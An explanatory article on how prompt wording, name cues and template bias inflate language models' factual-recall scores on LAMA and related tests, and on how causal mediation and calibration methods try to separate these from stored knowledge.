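# Tracing Prompt Bias in the Factual Recall of Language Models by Causal Intervention

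## How factual knowledge is tested and what causal mediation measures

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text or fill a gap in it. Models learn to do this from very large collections of writing, and they learn facts in the process. After "The capital of France is", for example, a good model assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris". Researchers call this factual recall. A model can also answer correctly without having stored the fact, because the wording of a question may favour certain answers whoever the question is about, an effect called prompt bias. To distinguish prompt bias from recall, researchers intervene by changing the words of the question, or the numbers inside the model while it runs, and measure how much the answer changes.

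*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested Google's BERT-large on the sentence "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", with the last word left blank. Conti was a composer from Florence. The model ranked Rome and Florence equal first, each with a probability of roughly one in six, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. Suppose Florence had come out slightly ahead. The model might have stored an association between Conti and Florence, which is *exact recall*. It might have guessed from the Italian form of his name, which is a *name cue*, and the fact that all five cities are Italian suggests this. Or the words "was born in" might favour a few famous cities, including Florence, even when the name is hidden, which would be *prompt bias*. The answer "Florence" alone doesn't show which of these happened, and several may be at work at once.

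### The LAMA test

The Conti sentence comes from LAMA (short for "language model analysis"), a test that Petroni and colleagues built and that most of this research starts from. LAMA uses *fact triples*, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Conti, born in, Florence). A *template* such as "[X] was born in [Y]" expresses the relation, and filling in the subject turns it into a *prompt*. Petroni and colleagues adopted the working definition that a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object.

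The facts come from four sources. Google-RE and T-REx prompts use one handwritten template for each relation. ConceptNet prompts are existing sentences with the object blanked out, and SQuAD prompts are questions rewritten as statements with a gap.

| Part of LAMA | Contents | Facts | BERT-large, P@1 | Comparison system, P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | places and dates of birth, places of death | 5,527 | 10.5 | 7.6 (relation extractor) |
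| T-REx | 41 relations from Wikidata | 34,039 | 32.3 | 33.8 (relation extractor) |
| ConceptNet | 16 common-sense relations | 11,458 | 19.2 | 4.8 (commonest object) |
| SQuAD | reading-comprehension questions | 305 | 17.4 | 37.5 (question-answering system DrQA) |

The score, *P@1* (precision at one), is the percentage of prompts for which the model's top prediction is the correct object, averaged over relations. When a subject has several correct objects, Petroni and colleagues removed the others from the ranking before checking the one being tested. Every answer is a single *token*, a word or piece of a word that a model reads and predicts as one unit. Longer answers would have needed search settings that make it less clear what the test measures. The models' own vocabularies ranged from about 30,000 tokens (BERT) to some 800,000 (ELMo, an older model), and a larger vocabulary makes the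 right word harder to rank first, so all the models had to choose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens.

BERT-large beat the other language models on all four parts, and people were struck by how close it came to systems built for the task. The relation extractor in the table is a program that pulls triples out of text. Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences known to state the test facts and helped it match up the names, while BERT got no text beyond the prompt. BERT-large scored 74.5% on the two T-REx relations that pair one subject with one object, such as capitals, and 24.3% on relations where subjects and objects both have several partners. The correct object was among its top ten predictions in about 60% of T-REx cases.

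Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models trained on growing amounts of text might become a workable alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text. They also warned that BERT's good scores did not mean it was answering "for the right reasons", since it could have learned which words tend to occur together. Two of their results lend some support to this concern. A rule that ignores the subject and always names the relation's most common object scores 22.0% on T-REx, two thirds of BERT-large's total. BERT-large also did better when its training text mentioned the object often, but not when it mentioned the subject often, which would be odd if the model stored facts about subjects.

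They used a single template per relation, acknowledging that other wordings would do better or worse, and so treated the scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. This holds only if a correct answer always reflects knowledge. If the answers that a template makes more likely happen to match the answers in the test, the score can overstate what the model knows. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, later traced much of BERT's success to such matches.

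LAMA scores are also hard to compare across papers. Cao and colleagues used the same 41 relations but filtered the facts by each model's own vocabulary, and their BERT-large scored 30.4%. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, report 48.1% for BERT-large. They dropped three ill-defined relations and kept only the 26,813 facts whose objects were single tokens for every model they tested. They also let the model choose only among objects that occur with the relation, so a birthplace prompt could not produce a word like "poverty". The model was the same in both papers, so the gap comes from the difference in set-up. Comparisons between models or templates are therefore meaningful only within the same set-up.

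### The parts of the model that an experiment can reach

BERT is a *masked* model, trained to fill in words hidden at random positions using the text on both sides. GPT-2 and Llama 2, which much of the work on internal mechanisms used, go *left to right*, predicting each token from the ones before it. The template "[Y] is the birthplace of [X]" therefore works for BERT but not for GPT-2, which would have to predict the city before processing the name. One can reword the sentence to put the gap at the end, but Rocchetti and Ferrara point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models* that one cannot then assume the effects stay the same size. The early evidence was divided between the two kinds of model partly by accident. Petroni and colleagues left GPT-2 out of LAMA because OpenAI had not yet released the large version, and the small one contained too little factual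 knowledge.

Both kinds of model are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, 24 in BERT-large and 48 in GPT-2 XL. Each layer adds to this vector twice, and researchers call the running total at each token position the *residual stream*. One addition comes from the *attention* sublayer, which carries information between positions. It has several heads, and each head computes weights that set how much one position takes from each of the others. The other addition comes from the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the gap, or at the final token, into probabilities.

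In a left-to-right model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Anything GPT-2 computes at "Conti" must therefore pass through attention to the final word, "in", before it can affect the answer. Several later experiments look for the layer where this transfer happens, or block the transfer.

An *activation* is any intermediate number or vector that the model computes. "Neuron" usually means a single number in one of these vectors, though papers differ on which vector.

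### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics and epidemiology. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The paper uses this example to define the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin. Giving or withholding the drug is the *intervention*, and aspirin is the *mediator*, the intermediate variable that carries part of the effect. In a language model, the intervention is a change to the input, the outcome is the probability of some answer, and any internal component can be the mediator.

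Write $x^*$ for the starting input, $x$ for the changed input, $Y$ for the outcome and $Z$ for the mediator, with subscripts for the conditions under which each takes its value. Pearl's definitions, averaged over cases, are then:

- total effect: $Y_x - Y_{x^*}$
- natural direct effect: $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}$ (change the input, but hold the mediator at its old value)
- natural indirect effect: $Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}$ (keep the input, but give the mediator the value it would have had after the change)

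The last two are hard to measure in patients, because no one can both treat and not treat the same person. With a model, researchers can easily run the same sentence twice, save an activation from one run and write it into the other. This is called *activation patching*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure as a series of steps: choosing two prompts that differ in one respect, saving the activations from one, overwriting a chosen activation in the other, recording the change in the output, and repeating this for every layer or component of interest.

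The arithmetic below for the Conti prompt uses invented numbers. "Corrupted" means that the experimenter has scrambled the name, for example by adding random noise to its vectors.

| Name in the prompt | Chosen activation | Probability of "Florence" |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 0.60 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0.10 |
| corrupted | restored to its clean value | 0.40 |
| clean | replaced by its corrupted value | 0.45 |

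Measured from the corrupted run, the total effect of the name is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Restoring the one activation raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, so the indirect effect through it is 0.30, or 60% of the total effect (0.30 / 0.50). Causal tracing, the method behind the best-known studies of factual recall, repeats this calculation across positions and layers.

The remaining 0.20 generally differs from the natural direct effect, which requires the fourth run, with the name intact and the activation corrupted, and equals 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. The direct and indirect effects then add up to 0.65, more than the total effect of 0.50. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect *of the reverse change*, from clean back to corrupted, which here gives 0.30 − (0.40 − 0.60) = 0.50. The remaining 0.20 is therefore the reverse direct effect with its sign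 flipped. Because a transformer is not linear, its input and mediator can interact, and the remainder matches the natural direct effect only when they do not.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the direct and indirect effects add up to the total again by defining the natural indirect effect (NIE) the other way round, with the input at its changed value. The indirect effect is then 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, and adding the direct effect of 0.35 gives 0.50. But the same activation now accounts for 30% of the total effect instead of 60%, so an NIE is hard to interpret without knowing which runs were used to calculate it. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland had called the two parts of this sum the "pure" direct and "total" indirect effects before Pearl's term "natural" became standard. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation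 for Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the direct effect as the total minus the indirect effect, so the two always add up to the total.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe restoring an activation as a test of whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and spoiling one as a test of whether it is necessary. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, restoring one recovers the answer, while spoiling one has almost no effect. If both are needed, restoring one has almost no effect, while spoiling one loses the answer. The invented activation above is closer to the first, redundant case, because restoring it has a large effect (60%) and spoiling it has only a moderate one (30%).

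### Tracing gender bias through GPT-2

Experiments that forced individual neurons on or off go back to 2017 and 2018. According to Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, the approach spread widely after Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, showed how to score neurons and attention heads by their causal importance. Vig and colleagues studied which parts of GPT-2 make it continue "The nurse said that" with "she", rather than how it recalls facts.

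Their outcome measure is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. In their worked example, "he" gets 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set one component's activation to its value in the "man" run. This scale has no natural unit. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that such measures can be used to rank components within a study but not to determine whether, for instance, BERT is more biased than GPT-2.

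Vig and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2 on 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small but 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training, not the architecture. To study attention heads, they used Winobias and Winogender, two collections of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and swapped "she" for "he".

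A small share of the components accounted for most of the effect. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all 144, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. For the head results, Vig and colleagues had first removed the examples with a negative total effect and the quarter of the rest with the smallest effects. This left 87 of 160 Winobias sentences and raised the average total effect in GPT-2 small from 0.115 to 0.249. Changing 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

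In every version of GPT-2, the separate effects of the attention heads added up to within about 11% of their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of the neurons added up to only 4.0, compared with a joint effect of 112.3, so adding up the effects of individual neurons would miss most of their joint effect.

Even for attention heads, effects are not nearly additive in every model. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, repeated the gender experiments on GPT-2, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B with a method that searches for whole sets of components. On Winogender, the best set containing 40% of the heads in GPT-2 small had an effect of 0.049, hardly more than the 0.044 from choosing the heads with the strongest individual effects. In Llama-3.2-1B, the corresponding effects were 2.449 and 0.366. In earlier experiments by Vig and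 colleagues (2020), whether BERT's effects looked concentrated in a few heads depended on how they scored continuations of several words, because there is no obvious way to score these with a masked model.

The study shows that the method works on a language model, but the bias it examined differs from prompt bias. The word "nurse" triggers the preference for "she", much as an Italian name triggers Italian cities, so in factual recall it would count as a cue from the subject. Prompt bias is what remains when the subject is removed, and the study included no runs without the subject.

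### Changing the prompt, the evaluation or the activations

Some experiments change the prompt by masking the name, replacing it with another, or rewording the relation, and then measure the change in the output, called the total effect. This shows that an answer depends on certain words and requires no access to the model's internals, but it does not show where in the network the dependence arises.

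Other researchers leave the model alone and change which facts are in the test, which answers compete, or what counts as correct. Elazar and colleagues did this when they restricted the candidate answers. If a score collapses under a fairer test, it was partly due to guesswork. However, correcting the benchmark does not remove bias from the network, and a drop in P@1 does not show which layers or heads are responsible.

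Only patching, which changes the activations, yields indirect effects. Because it measures the difference between two runs, it misses components that do the same thing in both. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a patch between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". The patch finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any that make the answer a country in both runs. In the Conti example, the template is intact in both the clean and corrupted runs, so its influence is already present in the 0.10 that remains after corruption and largely cancels out of the 0.50 total effect. Scrambling the name removes both exact recall and the name cue, and the total effect cannot separate them. To find where the template's own influence enters, an experiment has to vary the template between runs as well as the name.

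## What a model answers when the subject is removed

A model can score well on LAMA by inferring answers from names, even if it has stored few of the benchmark's facts. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, tested BERT-base on the native languages of four French actors. The model predicted French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis and Kurdish for Kad Merad. Someone who had never heard of these actors might make similar guesses from their names.

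To see how much such guesses matter, they removed the facts that can be guessed from a name and called the rest LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". One filter deletes every fact whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as (Fiat Multipla, produced by, Fiat). This removes 81% of the manufacturer facts. Another filter covers birthplaces, places of death, nationalities and languages. For each part of a person's name, BERT completes a sentence like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", with "city" or "country" replacing "language" depending on the relation. The filter deletes the fact if the correct answer is among BERT's top three for any part of the name.

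BERT's P@1 fell by 5 to 10 points. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) later ran both tests for *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, using the handwritten LAMA templates. Their BERT-base dropped from 37.1% to 27.2%, while Llama 2 7B dropped only from 51.9% to 46.7%. Llama 2 may guess from names less often, but the filter relies on BERT's associations and would miss a name cue that only Llama 2 had learned. The filter also removes some facts that BERT may well have stored, since a model can know that Marais spoke French and also associate his name with French. The drop therefore shows how much name cues could contribute to the score, and may overstate their actual contribution.

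Poerner and colleagues also tested E-BERT, a variant that replaces the pieces of a person's name with a single vector for that person and leaves the rest of BERT unchanged. E-BERT answered French for all four actors, and its accuracy fell less than BERT's on LAMA-UHN. But the new vectors come from a separate model trained on Wikipedia's text and links, so E-BERT's correct answers aren't evidence that BERT had stored the facts.

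Filtering names barely changes the score a model can get from the template alone. Xu and colleagues calculated this score by ignoring the subject and always giving the answer that a handwritten template favours most. With BERT-base, it is 5.2% on LAMA and 4.9% on LAMA-UHN, the name-filtered version.

### A test with evenly spread answers

The answers a template makes most likely can only improve accuracy if they are common in the test, and LAMA's answers are very unevenly distributed. *BEAR* (2024), a later test of relational knowledge, reports that "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of the facts in LAMA's relation between a place and its continent. Because of this unevenness, Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations but spreads the answers evenly.

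They sampled up to 50,000 facts per relation from Wikidata, the public database behind LAMA's T-REx facts, and grouped them by answer. They then deleted every group smaller than the median size and randomly sampled the larger ones down to the median, so each remaining answer is correct equally often within a relation. The table shows BERT-large's results with the handwritten templates, with shares averaged over relations.

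| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | about 34,000 | about 70,000 |
| Share of facts with the commonest correct answer | 22.04% | 1.68% |
| Share with one of the five commonest correct answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
| Share of prompts given the commonest prediction | 31.09% | 27.12% |
| Share given one of the five commonest predictions | 57.93% | 52.18% |
| P@1 | 30.36% | 16.47% |

The predictions hardly changed, even though the correct answers were completely different. On WIKI-UNI, BERT-large still gave one of five answers to more than half of the prompts, although those five could be right for only about 8% of the prompts. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between its predictions on the two tests was above 0.8. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship between the two sets of shares, with both rising and falling together, and 0 means no linear relationship.)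 RoBERTa-large, a masked model similar to BERT, behaved the same way, and its P@1 fell from 23.65% to 13.59%.

The fall in P@1 may have another cause, though. T-REx contains facts matched to sentences in text, while Cao and colleagues drew theirs at random from Wikidata, so WIKI-UNI may have more subjects that rarely appear in BERT's training text. A model without prompt bias would also do worse on obscure subjects. Another problem, reported in *BEAR*, is that seven of the 41 relations account for over half of WIKI-UNI's facts. Averaging over relations stops these seven from dominating P@1, but it gives small relations the same weight as large ones.

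### Masking the subject

To test whether BERT's predictions follow the template rather than the facts, Cao and colleagues replaced the subject's name with a second gap, as in "___ was born in ___", and recorded BERT's probabilities for the last word, called the *prompt-only distribution*. In more than half of the relations, this distribution had a correlation above 0.6 with BERT's predictions on WIKI-UNI with the subjects present. This held for handwritten templates, templates mined from text, and templates found by automatic search. They call this "guided guessing", in which the template supplies a range of likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

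The correlation compares totals over a whole relation, such as the share of all birthplace prompts that BERT answers with "London". A model that mostly recalled the facts would spread its answers evenly on WIKI-UNI, so a strong correlation with an uneven prompt-only distribution is evidence against recall as the main process. But the correlation doesn't show which of the "London" answers came from the template. Some of those people may have been born in London, and BERT may have stored that fact.

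Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, compared how high BERT-base ranked the correct answer for each LAMA fact with the subject present and with it masked. With handwritten templates, the correlation between the two ranks was only 0.26. Cao and colleagues used a different model and test, so this figure can't be compared exactly with their correlation of 0.6, but the gap is a reason not to assume that the 0.6 describes individual answers.

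### Why a worse question can score higher

Since Petroni and colleagues had treated their scores as a lower bound, other researchers looked for templates that would bring out more. Cao and colleagues suspected that the improved templates were instead a better match for LAMA's uneven answers. They measured the match with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let $A(y)$ be the share of a relation's facts whose answer is $y$, and $T(y)$ the probability of $y$ in the prompt-only distribution. Then

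$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A\,\|\,T)=\sum_y A(y)\,\log\frac{A(y)}{T(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the template gives little probability to common answers. Swapping $A$ and $T$ changes the result. If half of the answers are London and half are Paris, and the template gives 0.9 to London and 0.1 to Paris, the divergence is 0.51 as written above and 0.37 after the swap. Cao and colleagues name the two distributions they compared but don't give a formula or direction, so their figures can only be compared with one another.

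The average divergence was 12.27 for the handwritten templates, which scored 30.36% on LAMA with BERT-large. For mined templates it was 10.40, with a score of 39.49%, and for searched templates 10.27, with a score of 40.36%. Some of the individual templates are stranger than these averages suggest:

| Relation | Template | Origin | P@1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| citizenship | x is y citizen | handwritten | 0.00 | 24.67 |
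| citizenship | x returned to y | mined | 43.58 | 6.32 |
| work location | x used to work in y | handwritten | 11.01 | 19.07 |
| work location | x was born in y | mined | 40.25 | 2.21 |
| instance of | x is a y | handwritten | 30.15 | 22.98 |
| instance of | x is a small y | mined | 52.60 | 13.98 |

The template "was born in" is about birthplace, but on work location it scores almost four times as high as the template about where a person worked, so anyone choosing templates by LAMA score would pick it. Because the two templates differ in meaning, this is a separate matter from score changes between equivalent templates. With the subject masked, "was born in" already leads the model to predict roughly the cities that are common answers in this part of LAMA.

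Cao and colleagues concluded that better prompts fit the answer distribution more closely, rather than retrieve more knowledge. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because a template that expressed the relation clearly would also be expected to produce, on average, answers like the real ones, and so have a low divergence. The divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't distinguish a template that favours the wrong cities from one that fails to convey that the answer should be a city.

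Another of their experiments suggests that the failure to convey the type matters a great deal. They put ten solved examples of the same relation before each prompt, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", none of which contained the correct answer. BERT-large's average P@1 rose from 30.36% to 36.23%, with gains of 26 points for work location and 43 points for citizenship. For work location, the share of predictions that were cities rose by 71 points, which means that fewer than three in ten had been cities with "used to work in" alone. These gains bring both handwritten templates close to the mined ones in the table.

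The examples did little to help BERT choose among cities or among countries. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer rose in rank in 33% of cases, fell in 31% and kept its rank in the rest. When Cao and colleagues instead added a retrieved paragraph about the subject, P@1 rose to 41.44%, but only because many paragraphs contained the answer. When the paragraph didn't contain it, P@1 fell by about two points.

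Results from Xu and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they restricted the model to answers of the right type, BERT-large scored 38.7% with handwritten templates and 40.2% with LPAQA, a published set of mined and paraphrased templates. The gap was 1.5 points, compared with 9 in the experiments of Cao and colleagues. Most of the advantage of mined templates seems to come from eliciting the right kind of word. This is a more ordinary explanation than a lucky match with the cities that appear most often in LAMA, though it still isn't evidence of extra knowledge.

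### Subtracting the template's pull

If masking the subject reveals a template's bias, one can try to remove that bias from the model's answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-3. Their basic method divides each answer's probability after the real prompt by its probability after a dummy prompt such as "N/A was born in". They report that subtracting works better than dividing when the model can answer with any word. On LAMA, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 23.5% to 30.1% when the prompt contained no examples. With eight examples, it made almost no difference (63.8% before and 63.6% after).

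Xu and colleagues made their correction inside the model. They first measured how biased each template is, as the distance between its prompt-only distribution $P$ and the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every candidate the same probability. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a version of KL that is always finite and doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions:

$$\text{bias}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+U).$$

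With the subject masked, BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90% in the template "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion". It also predicts "Christian" when the subject is Albanians or Afghanistan. Averaged over the 41 relations, BERT's bias was about the same for handwritten templates and LPAQA prompts. It was higher for AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, which are fitted to a separate set of training facts. AutoPrompt searches for a string of words, often meaningless to a reader, that makes the correct answers more probable. OptiPrompt learns input vectors instead of using words.

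For the correction, Xu and colleagues run the model twice, once with the subject and once with it masked. From each run they take the final-layer vector at the gap, $V_{T(x)}$ and $V_{T(\cdot)}$, and pass the difference to the output layer:

$$\tilde V_{T(x)}=V_{T(x)}-V_{T(\cdot)}.$$

They present this as an alternative to adjusting probabilities, and it does yield a corrected vector that is usable for other purposes. For choosing an answer, however, it amounts to nearly the same thing. The output layer is linear, so subtracting the vectors subtracts the scores of each word, and subtracting scores is equivalent to dividing probabilities. Apart from a constant that some models add for each word, the corrected answer is the candidate with the largest ratio

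$$\frac{p(y\mid \text{subject, template})}{p(y\mid \text{masked subject, template})}.$$

The correction therefore selects the answer whose probability the subject raises by the largest factor, which may not be the most probable answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a birthplace template alone gives Rome 0.40 and Florence 0.05. With Conti's name filled in, Rome has 0.45 and Florence 0.15. The ratios are 1.1 and 3, so the corrected answer is Florence, which is right. For a composer from Rome, the model might give Rome 0.80 and Florence 0.12. The ratios are 2 and 2.4, so the correction replaces a confident correct answer with a wrong one.

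Xu and colleagues report these P@1 scores for BERT-base, before and after correction:

| Templates | LAMA | LAMA-UHN | WIKI-UNI | Always the template's favourite, on LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 37.1 → 32.4 | 27.2 → 22.5 | 20.0 → 24.2 | 5.2 |
| LPAQA | 38.1 → 31.0 | 29.0 → 21.2 | 19.7 → 24.3 | 6.4 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9 → 33.4 | 33.4 → 22.1 | 20.6 → 24.7 | 13.5 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7 → 34.1 | 39.8 → 23.1 | 23.1 → 25.7 | 16.5 |

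Correction cut OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates on LAMA from 12.6 points to 1.7. With BERT-large it still led by 6.4 points, so the fitted template may bring out something that the handwritten one doesn't. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern with handwritten templates, falling from 51.9% to 48.4% on LAMA and rising from 27.5% to 31.9% on WIKI-UNI. Because Llama 2 has no mask token, Xu and colleagues used "N/A" as its dummy subject.

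The researchers interpret the losses on LAMA as the removal of an inflated score. They show that the correct answers lost through the correction mostly involved words that the template favours, up to about 90% of them for the two fitted types. But the correction lowers the scores of those words, so this would happen even if the model had recalled every lost fact. A second check has the same problem. After they deleted the facts whose answers were among the 32 words a template favours most, the correction improved LAMA scores by up to 10.8 points. But this deletion left the facts that the correction was likely to help.

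WIKI-UNI is the better test because its facts weren't selected according to which answers a template favours. Some gain is still expected there, since dividing by the prompt-only distribution works best when all answers are equally common, as they are in WIKI-UNI. In LAMA, some answers are more common than others, so a large city is a sensible guess when nothing is known about a person, but the correction removes that guess whether or not it is reasonable.

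The scores help explain why WIKI-UNI is harder. If prompt bias were the only reason, the corrected scores on the two tests should be about equal. With handwritten templates, the correction shrinks the gap from 17.1 points to 8.2 for BERT-base and from 24.4 to 16.5 for Llama 2. Unless the correction leaves a lot of bias behind, a large part of the drop that Cao and colleagues reported probably comes from harder facts.

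Correction raised GPT-3's LAMA score but lowered the other models' scores, probably again because of the list of candidates. GPT-3 could answer with any word, so correction could remove generic continuations that are never right. Xu and colleagues had excluded those continuations from the start, so correction could remove only the preference among plausible answers.

Subtracting at the final layer can't locate the bias either, since it would work equally well whether the template had its influence in layer 2 or layer 20.

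### Templates fitted to training facts

Wang and colleagues studied the same bias, which they called *object bias*, in templates that an optimiser had fitted to training facts. They masked the subject, took the ten highest-scoring answers, converted their scores to probabilities and calculated the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Ten equally likely answers give the maximum of about 2.30, and lower values mean more bias. In BERT-base, handwritten templates averaged 2.08 and AutoPrompt 1.90. Prefix-tuning, which adds learned vectors in front of a handwritten template, had an entropy of 2.00. P-tuning, which learns the whole template as vectors, had the lowest, at 1.75.

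The correlation between the correct answer's rank with and without the subject was also higher for fitted templates, ranging from 0.37 for Prefix-tuning to 0.43 for P-tuning, than for handwritten ones, at 0.26. When Wang and colleagues looked only at the prompts that BERT got wrong, the correlation rose to 0.48 for P-tuning but did not change for handwritten templates. This suggests that some of the errors come from the bias.

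To find the cause of the extra bias, Wang and colleagues cut the two largest groups of answers in each relation's training facts down to the size of the third, then refitted the P-tuning template. Its entropy rose from 1.75 to 1.92, about halfway to that of the handwritten templates, so the skew in the training answers is one cause. P@1 on LAMA fell only from 49.4% to 48.8%. With Prefix-tuning it fell by 5.2 points, which they attribute to having fewer training facts.

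The paper's method, MeCoD, keeps all the training facts. It adds one term to the training objective that rewards evenly spread predictions when the subject is masked, and another that pushes the model's vector at the gap away from the favoured answers when the subject is present. With MeCoD, P-tuning's entropy rose to 2.14 and its LAMA score to 50.4%. On WIKI-UNI, P-tuning scored 22.9% with MeCoD and 22.3% without it, while handwritten templates scored 14.8%.

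This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, whose correction lowered OptiPrompt's score on LAMA by more than 15 points. A worked example from Wang and colleagues offers an explanation. They used Prefix-tuning to ask for Douglas Adams's native language. With the subject masked, French, Russian and English ranked first, second and fifth before MeCoD, and 257th, 213th and 279th after it, so the entropy was now calculated over ten other words. With Adams's name present, English, French and Russian still ranked first, second and third. At least in this case, training changed the model's answers far more when the subject was masked than when it was present, so a flat prompt-only distribution does not guarantee that the template has stopped biasing the model's answers.

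### Does a masked subject isolate the template?

Removing a subject always means replacing it with something else. In BERT, a mask stands for one hidden token, which might be "He" or a short surname. Cao and colleagues used one mask regardless of the name's length, while Wang and colleagues used one for each token in the name. Either way, BERT's prediction reflects the kinds of subject that usually appear in such a sentence, and even a perfectly informed model would assign a higher probability to an unknown person coming from London than from a village. Yet all of these corrections treat an even distribution as the ideal, an assumption *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies in the method of Zhao and colleagues. *UniArk* (2024), a later method for reducing bias in factual prompts, distinguishes a template's bias toward certain objects, $P(o\mid t)$, from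 the probability of the template itself, $P(t)$. Masking the subject estimates only the bias toward objects.

The subject also indicates what type of answer is needed. "[X] is located in [Y]" could call for a city, a country or a building, depending on what X is. Masking X removes this information along with the subject's identity. Cao and colleagues found that this explains most of the relations with a low correlation between the prompt-only distribution and the full predictions. In mediation analysis terms, the subject and template interact, so a masked run measures the template's effect only for one unusual subject, the mask.

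The choice of dummy matters. Zhao and colleagues tried nine dummy inputs on film-review classification. Using "the" raised accuracy from an uncorrected 66.5% to 69.1%, while using "the man." raised it to 79.4%. Every dummy helped, but the differences among them were nearly as large as the largest gain. The researchers chose to average three dummies: "N/A", a mask and an empty string.

Dummies can also have their own bias. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that correcting GPT-J with "N/A" made it lean toward "positive" on sentiment tasks, and that a single random English word worked better. On three sets of tweets, with no examples in the prompt, correcting with "N/A" lowered GPT-J's score from 56.0 to 30.9, while correcting with random words from the tweets raised it to 65.9. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the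 model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", the model tends to answer yes because the two texts match.

These are classification tasks, and none of the studies in this group repeated the comparison on birthplaces or religions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that masking may not be the best way to estimate the bias. Fei and colleagues' remedy, random words from the same domain, is awkward for factual recall because the natural equivalent would be random names, which bring back the cues that masking was supposed to remove. Averaging over names from many countries would reduce this problem, but the average would depend on which countries were included. Even with an invented name, someone has to judge whether the answer comes from the prompt or the name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) attributes GPT-2 XL's answer "Canada" for the fictional Balo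 Windhair to prompt bias, and its answer "Ukraine" for the also fictional Serok Nuvrome to the name.

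## Why scores change with the wording of the question

BERT-large correctly completes "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but it completes "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar and fills the gap in "Adriaan Pauw is a ___-born person" with Luxembourg. Only the template changes, so it must cause the different answers. A model has a *prompt preference* when its score depends on which of several equivalent templates the researcher uses. Prompt bias can cause this, because templates that bias the model toward different cities will often produce different answers. But a model can have a very strong prompt bias without a prompt preference, for example if it answers "London" to every birthplace question, however worded.

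### ParaRel

The Pauw prompts come from ParaRel, a collection of 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. Elazar and colleagues built it to measure how often a model gives the same answer to paraphrases. They started with LAMA's own template for each relation and added the LPAQA templates that were paraphrases of it. They then took more templates from Wikipedia sentences containing a known subject and object, and wrote some themselves. Two more experts checked the result and discarded any template they couldn't agree on. Each relation has between 2 and 20 templates, with an average of 8.63.

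Consistency is the share of template pairs for which the model's top answers about the same fact match. A relation with $n$ templates gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs per fact. The calculation covers only the 31 relations in which a subject has a single correct object, because in other relations two different answers can both be right. For example, Greece shares a border with both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model could give one answer to one wording and the other to another. The restricted list of candidate answers makes agreement easier.

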